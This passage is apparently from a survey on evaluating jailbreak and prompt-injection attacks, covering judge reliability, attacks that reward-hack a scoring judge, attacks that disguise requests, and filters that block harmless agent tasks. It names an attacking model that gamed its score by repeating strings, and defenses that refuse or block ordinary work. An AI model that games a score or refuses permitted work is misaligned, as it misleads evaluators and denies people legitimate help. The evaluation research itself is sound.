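An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which a program can check. But deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded requires judging a piece of text. Schwinn and colleagues note that the boundaries are unclear between an outright refusal, an answer that goes along with the request but is wrong, and a plainly harmful answer. Some benchmarks also count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models against it.

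Most of the warning signs compare attack success rates. If a judge is lenient with one attack and strict with another, the comparison can suggest gradient masking even when there is none.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Chen and colleagues scored I²-GCG this way. The method takes almost no compute, but it can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful answer as a refusal.

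A classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled replies. HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, takes the request and the reply and outputs yes or no. Many researchers instead give written grading instructions to a general-purpose language model.

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking the other three, but it is slow. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 replies. A Best-of-N run on one request can produce 10,000 replies.

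### Empty jailbreaks

An earlier paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic was enough to jailbreak GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then tested 17 jailbreak methods on four models, using 60 forbidden requests. They included one model with no safety training so that the data would contain some truly harmful answers. Five people rated how far each reply had been jailbroken, and Souly and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

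The table compares several automatic judges with the median human rating. The rank correlation measures whether a judge puts the 17 methods in the same order as people do:

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with grading instructions | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
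| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The refusal list was misleading for comparing attacks, because the methods it ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low. Souly and colleagues explain that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

Their own judge asks a language model whether the reply refused (1 or 0) and how specific and convincing it was (each from 0 to 1):

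$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A vague reply rated 0.25 on both scales scores 0.25 overall, but it would count as a full success under the refusal list. Souly and colleagues tested this judge on their own requests, which may have favoured it, but HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well.

### One set of replies, five success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 replies that three people each had already labelled. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flags that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful replies that it flags. The last column follows from these figures and shows the success rate that each judge would have reported:

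| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The three language models in the lower rows are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger or better-instructed judges may do much better. The replies also come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier.

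Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. That works on these 596 replies, but precision depends on the share of replies that are harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If it made the same errors on a well-defended model that gave harmful answers only 2% of the time, it would report a success rate of about 18%, and the correction would lower this only to 15%. The real error would probably be smaller, because most replies from such a model would be plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, a tester should measure precision on a sample of replies from the evaluation being scored.

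### When a judge can reverse a comparison

A poor judge doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison. Suppose that an attack's true success rate is $a$, and that the judge flags a share $r$ of the harmful replies and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. With one reply per request, the measured rate is

$$ra + f(1-a) = f + (r-f)\,a.$$

If $r$ is greater than $f$ and both are the same for every attack, the judge's errors narrow the gap between two attacks' scores, but the better attack still scores higher. The order can reverse only if the judge's errors differ between attacks.

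With invented numbers for 100 requests, a lenient judge might count every reply that isn't a refusal, and a strict judge only the harmful answers:

| Attack | Refusals | Useless answers | Harmful answers | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Gradient-free attack | 20 | 55 | 25 | 80% | 25% |

The gradient-free attack leads by 30 points under the lenient judge, so the tester suspects masking, but the gradient attack leads by 15 points under the strict judge. This could happen if, for instance, the gradient-free attack scrambles requests so badly that the model no longer detects that they are harmful but can't answer them properly either.

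Judges' errors do differ in this way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks, including plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automatic judges did little better on average than guessing. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

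These accuracies are so low partly because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which probably explains why the HarmBench classifier did so badly here even though it agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to know how useful a reply would be to an attacker. It is unclear how often StrongREJECT's judge was wrong, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but lists the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what those counts give.

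Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to a judge's false alarms because it makes so many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that never gets a harmful answer will still appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 1,000 independent attempts, and on nearly all after 10,000. A success rate that keeps rising with compute may therefore reflect errors by the judge. The human review in Hughes and colleagues' tests guarded against this.

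### Attacks that exploit the score

An attack that optimises a score may raise it without achieving the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened in Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack on StruQ. They scored each attempt by how probable it made a target phrase in the defended model's output, and let the attacking model write both the phrase and the text around it. The attacking model quickly learned to repeat the same string many times. Language models tend to continue repetitive text, so these attempts scored highly without testing StruQ's defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for such tricks, so StruQ's reported defeat shouldn't depend on reward hacking.

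For circuit breakers and RPO, the score that guided the same attack included the output of HarmBench's classifier. Any attack trained this way may learn to produce replies that the classifier wrongly flags, so people or a different judge should give the final verdict. Otherwise, the comparison with GCG is unfair, because GCG gets no feedback from the judge and a gradient-free attack that does could score higher by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

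AgentDojo's automatic check makes prompt injection easier to judge, but it sometimes failed in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, and people had to decide appeals.

### Attacks that do worse than no attack

Judges and attacks can also make success rates too low. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 16 attacks that don't need a model's weights on 11 models, with 100 harmful requests each. Half the requests were ones that models often answer without any attack. Ministral 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the attacked ones, averaged over the 16 attacks. The strongest attack had a 71.0% success rate.

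Many of the attacks disguise the request, for example by writing it as computer code, drawing it with text characters, or reversing its words. Ministral often failed to decode the disguised request. The average attack turned a harmful answer into a harmless one on 38.9% of requests and did the opposite on 8.7%.

The image checklist has no corresponding sign because an image attack only needs a wrong answer, and a confused classifier gives one. A jailbreak fails if it confuses the model, because the model has to understand the request and answer it competently. An image attack can fall below its baseline only by correcting the classifier's mistakes, as one faulty attack did in tests by Zimmermann and colleagues.

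An attacker can always send the plain request. On Ministral, an attacker who tried that first, and used an average attack only when it failed, would succeed on about 64% of requests. A success rate below the plain-request baseline therefore shows that the attack is damaging the requests, and is not evidence of robustness or masking. To confirm this, a tester could disguise harmless questions in the same way and check whether the model can answer them.

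The same problem distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 12.0% of plain requests and 38.9% of attacked ones. A tester who looked only at attacked requests would conclude that Ministral was safer than GPT-4.1.

The way success is judged can also produce a false sign of masking. Hong and colleagues ran four more attacks, including GCG, that need access to the model's weights. On Ministral, these averaged 48.3%, compared with 24.8% for the attacks that don't need the weights. The order was reversed on Qwen3 8B, where the attacks that use the weights averaged 30.7% and the others 44.0%. Neither model had an added defense. Qwen3 seems to have been much better at processing the disguised requests, since the average attack that doesn't use the weights turned a harmless answer into a harmful one on 35.9% of requests, compared with 8.7% for Ministral.

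Replies to disguised requests are also hard to judge. Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier judge 100 saved replies to an attack that rewrites the request as a role description. The classifier flagged 18% of the replies when given the original request and 89% when given the rewritten one. A GPT-based judge that saw only the replies flagged 61%. Hong and colleagues didn't collect human labels, so it isn't clear which figure is closest to the truth.

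The choice of judge changed whether RPO appeared to help. RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points according to the GPT-based judge and lowered it by 2.0 points according to a list of refusal phrases. The HarmBench classifier showed no clear effect.

### Filters that block harmless use

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, and gradient-free attacks would do no better against it than gradient attacks. To rule out this kind of robustness, a tester has to report how many harmless inputs the defense blocks (false positives) alongside the attack success rate.

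Nasr and colleagues don't give false positive rates for the filters they broke, but they do report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent completed with each filter in place:

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 57% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 77% | 58% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 42% | 29% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% | 31% |

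They write that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, but their own figures show no such loss for PromptGuard.

The Protect AI detector seems to have stopped attacks on Gemini hardly better than random blocking would have. Gemini completed 47% fewer tasks with the detector than without it. A filter that interrupted 47% of all runs at random would have lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 30% to about 16%, and the detector lowered it to 15%. PIGuard reduced the number of completed tasks just as much but stopped the standard attack every time, so it did distinguish that attack from ordinary data. The comparison with random blocking is rough, because the ordinary tasks and the attacks used different sets of scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues left some attacks out for the Protect AI detector.

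Task completion alone doesn't determine a filter's false positive rate, because agents also fail for other reasons and may read several documents per task. A filter that blocks 5% of harmless documents will interrupt about 40% of tasks that require ten such documents. A false positive rate that looks acceptable for single documents can make an agent much less useful.

The choice of harmless tasks also affects how successful a defense appears. Hong and colleagues tested a simple output filter, which checks replies against a list of forbidden phrases, on six proprietary or hosted models. The filter reduced the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 60.6 points. A multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the harm from SmoothLLM. On five open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered scores on two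 tests of following detailed instructions by 13.0 and 13.9 points.
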